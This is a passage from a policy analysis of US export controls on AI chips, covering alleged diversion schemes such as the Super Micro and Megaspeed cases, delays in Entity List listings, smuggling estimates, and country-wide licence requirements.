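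But Super Micro would have had to let an independent auditor do this. If the charges are true, the company had noticed the problem and senior people stopped it from acting. More red flags would not have helped much while the people who wanted the sales could influence who investigated them. Cadence had the same weakness, since its sales staff concealed information the compliance staff needed.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. Chang remains at large.

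On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the conspirators acted partly for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and its customers. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who was behind the orders. One of his businesses develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). A seller who looked up Shao's other companies might have found the missile and radar business, even if no name on the order matched a list.

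Super Micro is not a defendant. *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) presents the company as a victim of schemes that deceived both its compliance team and federal authorities. The compliance team's holds partly support that account. However, the law can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, and one of the accused sat on Super Micro's board.

### A chip designer between TSMC and Huawei

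A factory that makes chips to other companies' designs faces a different problem, because the customer can misrepresent the product as well as itself. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found silicon made by TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer that had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020.

Press reports traced the chips to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on any US list at the time. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. US officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million dies, the main silicon pieces of the 910B, before the supply stopped. This account comes from a laboratory examination, journalists and unnamed officials, so it deserves less confidence than an admission in a settlement.

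A name search could not have connected Sophgo with Huawei. But TSMC had the chip design, and its engineers could have compared it with Huawei's earlier processors or asked why Sophgo needed so many chips. BIS later took this approach in a rule for chip factories, which presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless the designer, the packaging company or the number of transistors gives the factory grounds to treat it otherwise.

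### The cases side by side

| Case and status | Visible buyer | Who was listed | What the paperwork claimed | What exposed or stopped it | How long it ran | Check that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence (admitted) | CSCC, later Phytium | NUDT, from the first day | Customer was CSCC | Internal reviews stopped sales | 2015 to 2021 | Matching the installation address |
| Seagate (admitted) | Huawei | Huawei | Customer named openly | Seagate announced its position | 13 months | Establishing that the drives needed a licence |
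| Northwestern Polytechnical (press report) | The university, through a local supplier | The university | Customer named openly | Procurement record | One known chip purchase | Controls on resale within China |
| ALX Solutions (alleged) | A California company | Nobody identified | Goods for forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | Shipping and payment records | October 2022 to July 2025 | Confirming the end user; comparing payer with recipient |
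| Hao Global (guilty pleas) | A Texas shell company | Nobody identified | Mislabelled goods | Federal investigation | October 2024 to May 2025 | Asking about money and premises |
| Janford Realtor (charged) | A Florida company | Nobody identified | False contracts and paperwork | Federal investigation | Until 2025 | Checking the line of business |
| Earthmade (alleged) | A California server business | Nobody identified | False end users | Shipping and payment records | Before October 2026 | Contacting the end users |
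| Super Micro (one guilty plea; others charged) | Company-1 in Southeast Asia | Nobody identified | Company-1 was the end user | Compliance holds, then a federal investigation | 2024 to 2025 | Independent audit of power and working servers |
| TSMC and Huawei (press reports) | Sophgo | Huawei | Chips for Sophgo | Examination of a Huawei processor | Until October 2024 | Comparing the design with Huawei's |

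The sixth column understates the delay in enforcement. Cadence ended its last transfers in early 2021 and settled in July 2025. Rajaraman and colleagues note that investigators reconstructed the ALX and Earthmade diversions months or years later. By then the chips had been available to their users for much of their useful life, and fines and prison sentences do not recover them.

The last column reflects hindsight. Distributors deal with many new companies that give a freight forwarder's address, and most are probably honest. Confirming every end user by telephone would have stopped some of these schemes but also delayed many legitimate sales. The delay is easier to justify for a $160 million order than for a box of graphics cards.

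### Orders that never became cases

In six of these cases, the seller dealt with a buyer that nobody has identified as listed. Sales that screening prevents do not normally lead to indictments, so enforcement cases mostly involve orders that screening could not catch. The six cases are therefore weak evidence that list screening stops few sales.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Diverters place 100 orders, and the software catches 95 percent of those that carry a listed name. Investigators later uncover 10 percent of the orders that went through, whether or not they carried a listed name. The two columns differ only in how often diverters use a listed name.

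| | 60 orders carry a listed name | 2 orders carry a listed name |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that screening stops | 57 | 1.9 |
| Listed-name orders that go through | 3 | 0.1 |
| Unlisted-name orders that go through | 40 | 98 |
| Share of later cases with an unlisted buyer | 93% | 99.9% |
| Chance that six cases all have unlisted buyers | 65% | 99% |

Screening stops more than half of all orders in the first column and about one in fifty in the second. But six cases with unlisted buyers would be unsurprising in either column, and are only about 1.5 times as likely in the second as in the first.

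A better reason to think that reality is closer to the second column is that the lists are public and free to search, so anyone planning a diversion can check a company's name before using it. People who forge end-user statements are unlikely to put a blacklisted university on the order form.

The lists still make it harder for a listed buyer to get chips. The buyer has to find a middleman, pay for the service and accept the risk that the middleman keeps the money or talks to investigators. Some buyers may give up or buy fewer chips. Others return with a new company, and the seller's records then show one refused order and one successful one. Enforcement files don't show how many buyers gave up or how many returned. BIS could learn more by asking distributors to report refused orders and checking whether the same addresses, directors or payers appeared later under other company names.

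The cases are also a biased sample of the schemes that succeeded. American prosecutors can most easily reach people and documents in the United States, so front companies in Texas and California are probably overrepresented compared with firms that buy and resell entirely in Asia. Very large or careless schemes attract attention. A diverter who shipped a few servers a month through a genuine data-centre business and kept tidy accounts might never appear in these cases.

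### How much gets through

Estimates of total smuggling are meant to include schemes that nobody has prosecuted. The best-known comes from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, which estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide, and the estimate relies heavily on press reports and other indirect evidence.

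A Financial Times investigation estimated that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025, according to Rajaraman and colleagues. Reporters examined sales contracts and company filings and spoke to people with knowledge of the deals. This method gives better evidence that particular sales took place, but it can miss sellers whose contracts the reporters never saw.

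The two estimates are easier to compare in chips. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $1 billion buys 20,000 chips, an annual rate of 80,000. That is well within the think tank's range, though below its middle estimate. Smuggled servers often sell at a premium, and at higher prices the same money buys fewer chips.

The later Super Micro charges suggest that the newspaper's figure may be low. Prosecutors allege that one scheme sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China in about three weeks, near the start of those three months. The periods may not overlap exactly, and the prices come from different points in the supply chain. Still, if both figures are right, this one scheme made up a very large part of the trade at that time. It seems at least as likely that the reporters saw only some of the trade.

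Dennis adds up the sums in court documents for the Super Micro, Earthmade, Texas and Tampa cases and gets roughly $974 million. This figure is newer, but it is a poor estimate of the total because it combines different kinds of amounts: three weeks of alleged diversion at Super Micro, the full value of the Earthmade scheme, completed and attempted exports from Texas, and $3.89 million in payments received in Tampa. Replacing the three-week figure with all $2.5 billion of Company-1's purchases would raise the sum to almost $3 billion, but prosecutors have not alleged that all of those servers went to China.

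Even so, the larger sum allows a rough comparison, since it would buy about 59,000 chips at the same price. If 140,000 chips a year reached China throughout 2024 and 2025, these four cases would account for at most about a fifth of them, or a tenth if the true number were 300,000 a year. If most of Company-1's servers were diverted, the bottom of the think tank's range would be too low, since 10,000 chips a year comes to only 20,000 over the two years.

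These percentages depend on a guessed price and an uncertain total, and the Earthmade shipments may not all fall within those years. They suggest that prosecutors have found a meaningful part of the trade, mostly because of one very large case, Super Micro. Without that case, the remaining $464 million would represent about 9,000 chips, or about 3 percent of the middle estimate for two years.

### What Nvidia now accepts

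Nvidia long disputed that much diversion was taking place. Huang said in May 2025 that he had seen no evidence of it, and the company argued that building data centres from smuggled products made little technical or economic sense because it serviced only authorised products. This argument is reasonable for large clusters, which need replacement parts and software support, although a well-funded buyer can hire its own engineers. It is weaker for a university management school that wants two chips.

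Huang changed his position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, telling its chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (NPR, 2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were taking Nvidia's advanced chips to China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was working to improve its safeguards.

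Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). The cases partly support this, since most of the visible buyers were several steps away from Nvidia. But Nvidia chooses its sales channels, and it showed that it can simplify the chain by dropping more than half of its previous customers in Asia.

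Senators from both parties were unconvinced. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising profits at the expense of national security and asked why the government had let him, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Other questions concerned Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed.

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has told the Senate that some of these buyers are smugglers. That admission makes it harder for Nvidia to treat smuggling as a remote possibility when a particular order raises a red flag. It does not by itself make Nvidia liable for smuggled chips, because the EAR's knowledge standard applies to particular sales, and a general belief that smuggling happens does not meet it.

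## The Megaspeed case and the delay before a listing

Megaspeed International, the Singapore company that came up at the Senate hearing, rents out computing power for training AI models. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and added it to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. By then Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, and a seller who searched the list for its name before that date would have found nothing.

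### What Megaspeed bought, and for whom

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. According to *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, by Straits Times reporter Annabelle Liang (2026), it took its present name in March 2023 and passed to a firm called Huang Le Limited. That November a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, was managing director between those two dates, and US officials describe her as chief executive in June 2025.

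Liang, citing Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, and that Megaspeed became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $4.6 billion would buy 11,500 servers, or 92,000 chips. The sellers are less clear. Commerce asked Nvidia about both direct and indirect sales, and prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the conspirators acted partly for Megaspeed and its customers. Some of the servers may therefore have come through a server builder or a middleman.

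Megaspeed's customers are harder to identify. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that US officials have been investigating whether the company helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips. *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (Radar Digital, 2026) mentions billion-dollar prepayments linked to rentals of AI computing. Liang adds that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, allegedly to buy Nvidia servers.

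A Chinese customer that pays in advance for computing time has not necessarily diverted anything. This may have been a lawful rental if the servers stayed in Southeast Asia, since BIS did not restrict large-scale rentals to Chinese companies until November 2026, but it was diversion if someone moved the servers to China without a licence. An investigator therefore has to find out where the chips are as well as who paid for them.

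Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). On 12 November it announced that it had hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* that Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and plans to fight the listing.

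### What sellers could see at each date

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published most of the dates below in a joint statement on 16 November to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. Commerce was also facing criticism for moving slowly, so the departments had a reason to emphasise what they had done. But the dates are specific, and nobody seems to dispute them.

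| Date | What happened | Seller who searched only the Entity List | Seller with the government's or Nvidia's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation | No match | A customer under investigation for possible export violations |
| May 2025 | Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | No match | Investigators were tracing the customer's purchases |
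| June 2025 | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; US agents and Singaporean officials checked its site and interviewed Alice Huang | No match | The chips' designer had refused the customer, and agents had questioned its chief executive |
| October 2025 | Senator Tom Cotton publicly asked Commerce to investigate | No match | A criminal investigation, with the Justice Department in the lead |
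| 23 November 2026 | BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies | Match | Match |

Commerce began its investigation sometime in 2024, between 22 and 35 months before the listing. Nvidia's refusal came 17 months before the listing.

A "no sell" list is a company's own record of customers it will not supply. The company can add a name quickly, on whatever evidence it finds convincing, because a seller is normally free to turn down business. But the decision binds only that company. Megaspeed could still approach a distributor with Nvidia servers in stock, and the distributor would know about Nvidia's decision only if someone told it. The two departments did not say whether Nvidia had warned its partners.

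Faisal reported on 24 November 2026 that Nvidia's public directory still named Megaspeed as an official cloud partner. A reseller that checked it would have found an apparent endorsement from a company that had privately stopped selling to Megaspeed.

吳 (2026), *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, summarises press reports that Megaspeed's hardware imports continued after the June 2025 check. The same reports describe an apparent shortfall of about 50,000 chips in inventory data that Nvidia gave the government, which would be more than half of the 92,000 chips estimated above. Both claims are secondhand, and the inventory gap could reflect poor records rather than smuggling, so they deserve much less weight than the dates in the joint statement.

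A careful seller could have found warning signs in public sources. Singapore's company records showed that Megaspeed, a former gaming offshoot, changed its name once and its owner twice in 2023, shortly before it began buying servers on an enormous scale. From October 2025, a news search would also have turned up Senator Cotton's request for an investigation. swark.today's *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025) quotes his concern about "suspicious ownership, affiliations, or ties to U.S chip companies". A seller who had read that would have struggled to argue that it had no red flag to resolve, even though the official search still returned no match.

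### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. The Commerce Department chairs it, the State, Defense and Energy departments are members, and the Treasury takes part where appropriate. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026) sets out the procedure. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry. BIS then publishes a rule, which can take effect without advance notice or public comment.

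The committee needs reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts it can state, that a party has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A company can therefore be listed because of the risk it poses, before it has diverted anything. BIS relied on risk in this case, and its rule doesn't describe any diverted shipments. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule's reference to the "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion.

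The standard of proof for a listing is low because a listing controls future sales rather than punishing past ones. A criminal conviction, by contrast, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. If BIS had to prove a diversion before listing a company, it could act only after the chips had gone, and the proof might be in a Shenzhen warehouse that American inspectors cannot enter.

Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed as of 24 November. The December indictment in the Super Micro case names only individuals as defendants. The Justice Department is leading the criminal investigation of the company.

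The low standard can also harm an innocent company. A cloud provider that loses access to American hardware may go out of business before it can clear its name, and a single department can block its removal from the list. Megaspeed and Alibaba have been accused of posing a risk, but the published rule contains few facts they could rebut.

Majority voting apparently did not prevent a delay in listing Megaspeed. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November 2026 that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing the company "for months", but that "Commerce has the pen".

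The Trade Representative has no seat on the committee. State, Defense and the Treasury would have had a majority of three to two if the Treasury took part, but without it, State and Defense would also have needed Energy's vote. Bessent did not say whether the committee had ever voted. If his account is right, a majority of departments can favour a listing for months without getting one, because Commerce chairs the committee and issues the rule.

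Bessent was a party to this dispute. He had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Megaspeed at a White House meeting the week before, according to a CNN report summarised in *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy* (2026). Lutnick did not immediately commit to anything.

### Reasons to wait

A suspect learns from a listing that the government is watching. Megaspeed might have destroyed records, moved servers or started buying through a new company. Investigators may also want shipments to continue for a while to see where the goods go and who else is involved.

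This argument was strong in 2024 but much weaker after June 2025, when American agents visited Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. From then on, secrecy could protect only inquiries into suppliers and customers who had not yet heard about the visit. Prosecutors might still have worried that a lawsuit over the listing would force the government to reveal evidence.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. Commerce paused its inquiry because the Justice Department asked it to, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). 吳 summarises press reports that link a pause to a call or message from Nvidia's general counsel to investigators in August 2025. The two departments don't mention a pause and say only that Justice took the lead after the site check. Prosecutors often ask other agencies to stand back from a criminal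 case, so the request may have been routine. But it would better explain why Commerce stopped interviewing people than why the committee didn't list the company.

BIS also needed time to work out which companies to name. The seven are Megaspeed International, its parent Swiftdata, its Malaysian subsidiaries (MSFusion, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International), its Thai subsidiary, and Apex. The entries show some of the links between them. 日本時事新聞 points out that Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International have the same three addresses, including unit B0342 in a commercial complex in Johor. MSFusion has unit B0341 in the same complex.

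BIS had to list each subsidiary separately because it has suspended the Affiliates Rule. If the rule had been in force, entries for Swiftdata and Apex could have covered all seven companies, provided Swiftdata directly or indirectly owned at least half of each Megaspeed firm. Even so, it should not take 17 months to find six related companies, two of which are apparently next door to each other.

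Diplomacy may also explain the delay. The United States depends on Singapore's cooperation for visits like the one in June 2025, and suddenly listing Singaporean companies could have put that cooperation at risk. Singapore responded calmly in public. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the day after the listing that investigations into Megaspeed and talks with US authorities were continuing. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that Singapore did not want companies to use it "as a conduit" around US export controls.

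Relations with China may have mattered more. The listing was the first addition to the Entity List since October 2025, according to a Reuters report that Faisal cites. The United States and China reached their trade truce at the end of that month. 日本時事新聞 looked at the titles of 14 BIS rules from 2026 and found only two earlier ones about the Entity List. One removed a Turkish company and the other removed two addresses of a Hong Kong company. A year without additions fits a policy of not provoking Beijing, but it doesn't prove that anyone held back Megaspeed's listing for that reason. BIS was also willing to list a subsidiary of Alibaba while the truce was still in force.

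Megaspeed was still absent from the list on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), but it was on the list 13 days later. In the meantime, Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang had become a public scandal, and Bessent had gone on television and blamed Commerce. BIS may have been drafting the rule for some time, but the sequence suggests that public attention influenced the date of the listing more than new evidence did.

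### The case for acting sooner

Bloomberg's count of $4.6 billion of imports ends a year before the listing, so screening stopped none of them. The formula for the share of diverters that are stopped is based on the number of customers, so it counts a company as stopped even if BIS lists it after it has finished buying.

The imports averaged roughly $140 million a month, or 350 servers, from March 2023 to November 2025. At that rate, a listing in January 2025 would have subjected about $700 million of hardware to a licence requirement before Nvidia stopped selling in June. The true figure could be much higher or lower, since data-centre operators buy in large batches. A listing after June would have affected fewer sales if Nvidia's refusal was effective, and more if resellers were still supplying the company.

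Those months of sales must be weighed against the harm of listing the wrong company. In early 2025 Commerce knew of suspicious activity but had not yet checked the site or asked Nvidia for its records, so waiting was reasonable. By the end of June Commerce had visited the site and questioned the chief executive, and Nvidia had found the case serious enough to give up its largest customer in the region. It is hard to see why a standard of significant risk required much more, unless the site check turned up an innocent explanation, which the later criminal investigation makes unlikely.

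BIS could also have privately sent "is informed" letters to the big server builders and distributors, requiring them to get a licence for sales to Megaspeed. After the June visit, the letters would have revealed little that Megaspeed didn't already know. They would not have reached the many small resellers, and Megaspeed would have found them harder to contest than a published rule. But the largest sellers would have learned what Nvidia already knew. The departments' statement mentions no such letters.

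Nvidia could have done some of this itself by passing Megaspeed's name to its partners and removing Megaspeed from its directory. A company might hesitate to tell others that a customer is suspect, for fear of a lawsuit or of interfering with an investigation, but removing the customer from a list of recommended partners carries less risk.

I think the best sequence would have been a private letter in the summer of 2025, followed by a public listing once investigators no longer needed to protect their inquiries into other firms.

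### What the listing changes

Sellers now need a licence to send anything subject to the EAR to any of the seven companies, and BIS will normally refuse it. A Malaysian dealer, for example, needs a licence to sell Speedmatrix a used American server. For new AI chips, the listing adds less than it would have a week earlier, because BIS had just begun requiring licences for most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Sales to Apex already required one under the ultimate parent test.

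Goods already on their way when the rule took effect have until 23 December to arrive under the earlier terms. This covers a server that was on a ship to Johor on 23 November and needed no licence under those terms, but not an identical server still in the seller's warehouse.

The Entity List restricts listed companies as buyers, recipients and users, but Megaspeed would be the seller if it sold its own servers. Even so, Liang notes that BIS treats any kind of transaction with a listed company as a red flag. A buyer would have to ask how Megaspeed got the servers, because General Prohibition Ten forbids dealing in goods that the buyer knows were exported illegally. Moving the servers to another country could also require a licence.

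Repairs will become harder, since replacement parts and software from American suppliers need licences too, but Megaspeed would lose chips slowly. At the American supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45 percent, about 400 of Megaspeed's 92,000 chips would fail each year. Even if each failure disabled a whole eight-chip server, Megaspeed would lose less than 4 percent of its chips in a year, and its engineers could repair servers with parts from broken ones. Failed power supplies and network equipment would add to the losses, but many of those parts are easier to find elsewhere.

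The listing does not require Megaspeed to return any chips, switch them off or disclose where they are. If some are in China, whoever has them can keep using them. The law firm's inventory could help establish how many remain in Southeast Asia, but Megaspeed is paying for it. A count of labels would also prove little, given the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case.

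## Lists compared with country-wide licence requirements

While Megaspeed was buying its servers, a seller could supply any company in Singapore or Malaysia that was not on a list, had no parent in China and raised no unresolved red flag. Since 19 November 2026, selling the same servers in either country has required a licence, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

Under a restricted-party list, a company may receive the goods until the government names it, whereas under a country-wide licence requirement, nobody in the country may receive them until the government approves the sale, apart from stated exemptions. The difference matters most when officials know nothing about a buyer or are slow to act on what they know, because only the country-wide requirement holds the shipment until they approve it.

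### One order under both rules

Suppose M, the five-month-old company that ordered 400 AI servers, were in Kuala Lumpur instead of Manila, and its order reached a reseller in October 2026. The reseller finds no match on the lists, and M's only shareholder is Malaysian, so the sale needs no licence. M's lease provides power for only about 70 servers, which is a red flag, but the reseller decides whether M's explanation is good enough. If the reseller accepts it, the servers can ship that week. BIS may first see M's name in the export filing.

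If the order arrives in January 2027, the reseller has to apply to BIS and name the parties, the address and the intended use. The State, Defense and Energy departments can also review the application. The EAR give the government 90 days to decide or to refer the dispute to the president, not counting time BIS spends waiting for information. BIS can refuse the application, approve it, or approve it with conditions such as regular reports. A reseller that ships without a licence has broken the rule even if it believed M's story. In October, BIS would have had to show that the reseller knew of a planned diversion.

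A single licensing office can also detect a buyer who splits a large purchase among several sellers. M could order 70 servers from each of six resellers. Each order would fit the lease, and no reseller would know about the other five orders. In January all six resellers would have to apply to BIS, which could add up the orders and ask where M planned to install 420 servers.

### China and the 2023 extension

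The first country rule for AI chips was the October 2022 China-wide licence requirement, which BIS kept when it revised the controls a year later, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note.

A country rule still depends on a definition of the item, so a chipmaker can lawfully get around it by changing the chip, whereas a diverter gets around a list by changing the buyer's name. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the thresholds for the fastest tier: a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so the second test catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could use in large numbers. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia designed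 the A800 and H800 for China to comply with the 2022 thresholds, and that BIS changed the thresholds in 2023 to cover them.

The 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement to other countries that BIS thought posed security or diversion risks, as Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* explains. These included most of the Gulf states and Vietnam, but not Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand.

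A country-wide licence requirement need not amount to a ban, as exports to the Gulf states show. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". If the department had relied on the Entity List alone, neither company would have needed permission, so it could not have set those terms.

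### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have applied a licence requirement worldwide and then relaxed it in tiers. Buyers in 18 close allies could have bought the fastest chips almost freely, while buyers in countries under a US arms embargo would almost certainly have been refused. Most other countries fell into a middle tier, where companies without special approval would have shared a national limit equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027.

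Spain was in the top tier but Portugal was in the middle one, so the data-centre operator supplied from Lisbon would have had to compete for part of a national quota. Each buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. M's 400 servers contain 3,200 chips and would have needed one, but M could have avoided this by setting up a second company and ordering 1,600 chips for each.

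The quota's one advantage over every other measure discussed so far was that it did not depend on recognising the diverter. Even if officials had misjudged every buyer in a middle-tier country, the quota would still have limited how many chips could be diverted through the larger orders, though it limited honest buyers in the same way.

According to Morrison Foerster, industry and US partners and allies protested against it before BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The European Commission had objected because the rule treated some EU members worse than others. BIS formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026 but kept its worldwide reach over foreign-made chips.

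### H200 sales to China

In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review for H200-class chips bound for China, but only for applicants who meet certain security requirements, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). China may import at most half as many of these chips as US customers buy and may not use them for military purposes, according to Star Tribune's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first.

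The Chinese purchaser must also have export compliance procedures that include screening its own customers, according to a BIS press release quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The licence therefore depends partly on a Chinese company checking Chinese customers against American restrictions, though BIS has few practical ways to verify that it does.

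Licensing decisions are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish some of them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips and approvals for more than 879,000, about a quarter. The records cover December 2025 to May 2026, and BIS may have decided other applications since.

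The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this cast doubt on whether the Commerce Department had conducted "any serious national security review".

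The four companies account for 31 percent of the approved chips, so McGuire's figure is correct, but he described the chips as shipped and the records show only approvals. The Pentagon's list mainly restricts defence contracts and is not part of the Consolidated Screening List. The Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Even so, the Pentagon has a say in licensing, and Alibaba's and Tencent's size and government connections were already publicly known in January.

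Commerce replied that its January rule imposes significant extra requirements on applicants. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify about the exports before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, according to Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*.

### The five countries added in November 2026

The November rule requires a licence to send the controlled chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Commerce Secretary Lutnick found that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

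BIS issued the requirement without asking for comments first and will accept them until 19 January 2027. Qualifying shipments that were already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

No licence is needed if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States, but the exporter must report these sales. This exempts the large American cloud companies, which run data centres in several of the five countries and would otherwise file many of the applications.

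However, the alleged diverters in California, Texas and Florida were also American companies. If one of them had set up a subsidiary in Johor and named it as the end user, the sale would have looked exempt. The exemption would not legally have applied if the real user was in China, but the seller would have had to discover that itself, as it does when screening against a list. The required reports would at least have given BIS the subsidiary's name and the quantities. BIS could make the exemption harder to misuse by checking that each parent company has a business large enough to need the chips.

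Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises BIS for giving no country-by-country evidence for its choice. The enforcement cases described earlier provide some of that evidence. Prosecutors name Singapore and Malaysia in two of the schemes, and Malaysia and Thailand in a third. They do not name Indonesia or Brazil as a transit point in any of those cases, so BIS is asking companies in those two countries to accept a burden for reasons they cannot examine.

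### The enforcement cases under a country rule

The next table applies a country rule to the nine enforcement cases, assuming that the November requirement was already in force for goods that passed through Southeast Asia.

| Case | Route | Would the sale have needed a licence? | Who would have applied? | Could a false account still have passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Direct to China | Yes, if a China-wide rule had covered the goods | Cadence | Yes, under the name CSCC |
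| Seagate | Direct to China | Only if the EAR covered the drives | Seagate | Seagate named Huawei openly |
| Northwestern Polytechnical | Resale within China | Yes, and it already did | A Chinese supplier | The supplier could simply not apply |
| ALX Solutions | Singapore and Malaysia | Yes | ALX, the alleged diverter | Yes, with an invented end user |
| Hao Global | Abroad under false labels | Depends on the destination | Hao Global, the diverter | Yes, by describing the chips as something else |
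| Janford Realtor | Malaysia and Thailand | Yes | The alleged diverters | Yes, with false contracts |
| Earthmade | Malaysia and Singapore | Yes | Earthmade, the alleged diverter | Yes, with false end users |
| Super Micro | Company-1 in Southeast Asia | Yes, if Company-1 was in a covered country | Super Micro | Possibly, with false leases and replica servers |
| TSMC and Huawei | Taiwan to a Chinese designer | Yes, if the maker recognised a controlled chip | TSMC | Yes, by disguising what the chip was for |

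The November requirement would have added a review in ALX, Janford and Earthmade, and probably in Super Micro. It would have changed little in the three cases where goods went directly to a Chinese buyer, because the problem in each was a disguised customer, a dispute over coverage or a disguised product. BIS also can't review an unreported resale in Xi'an.

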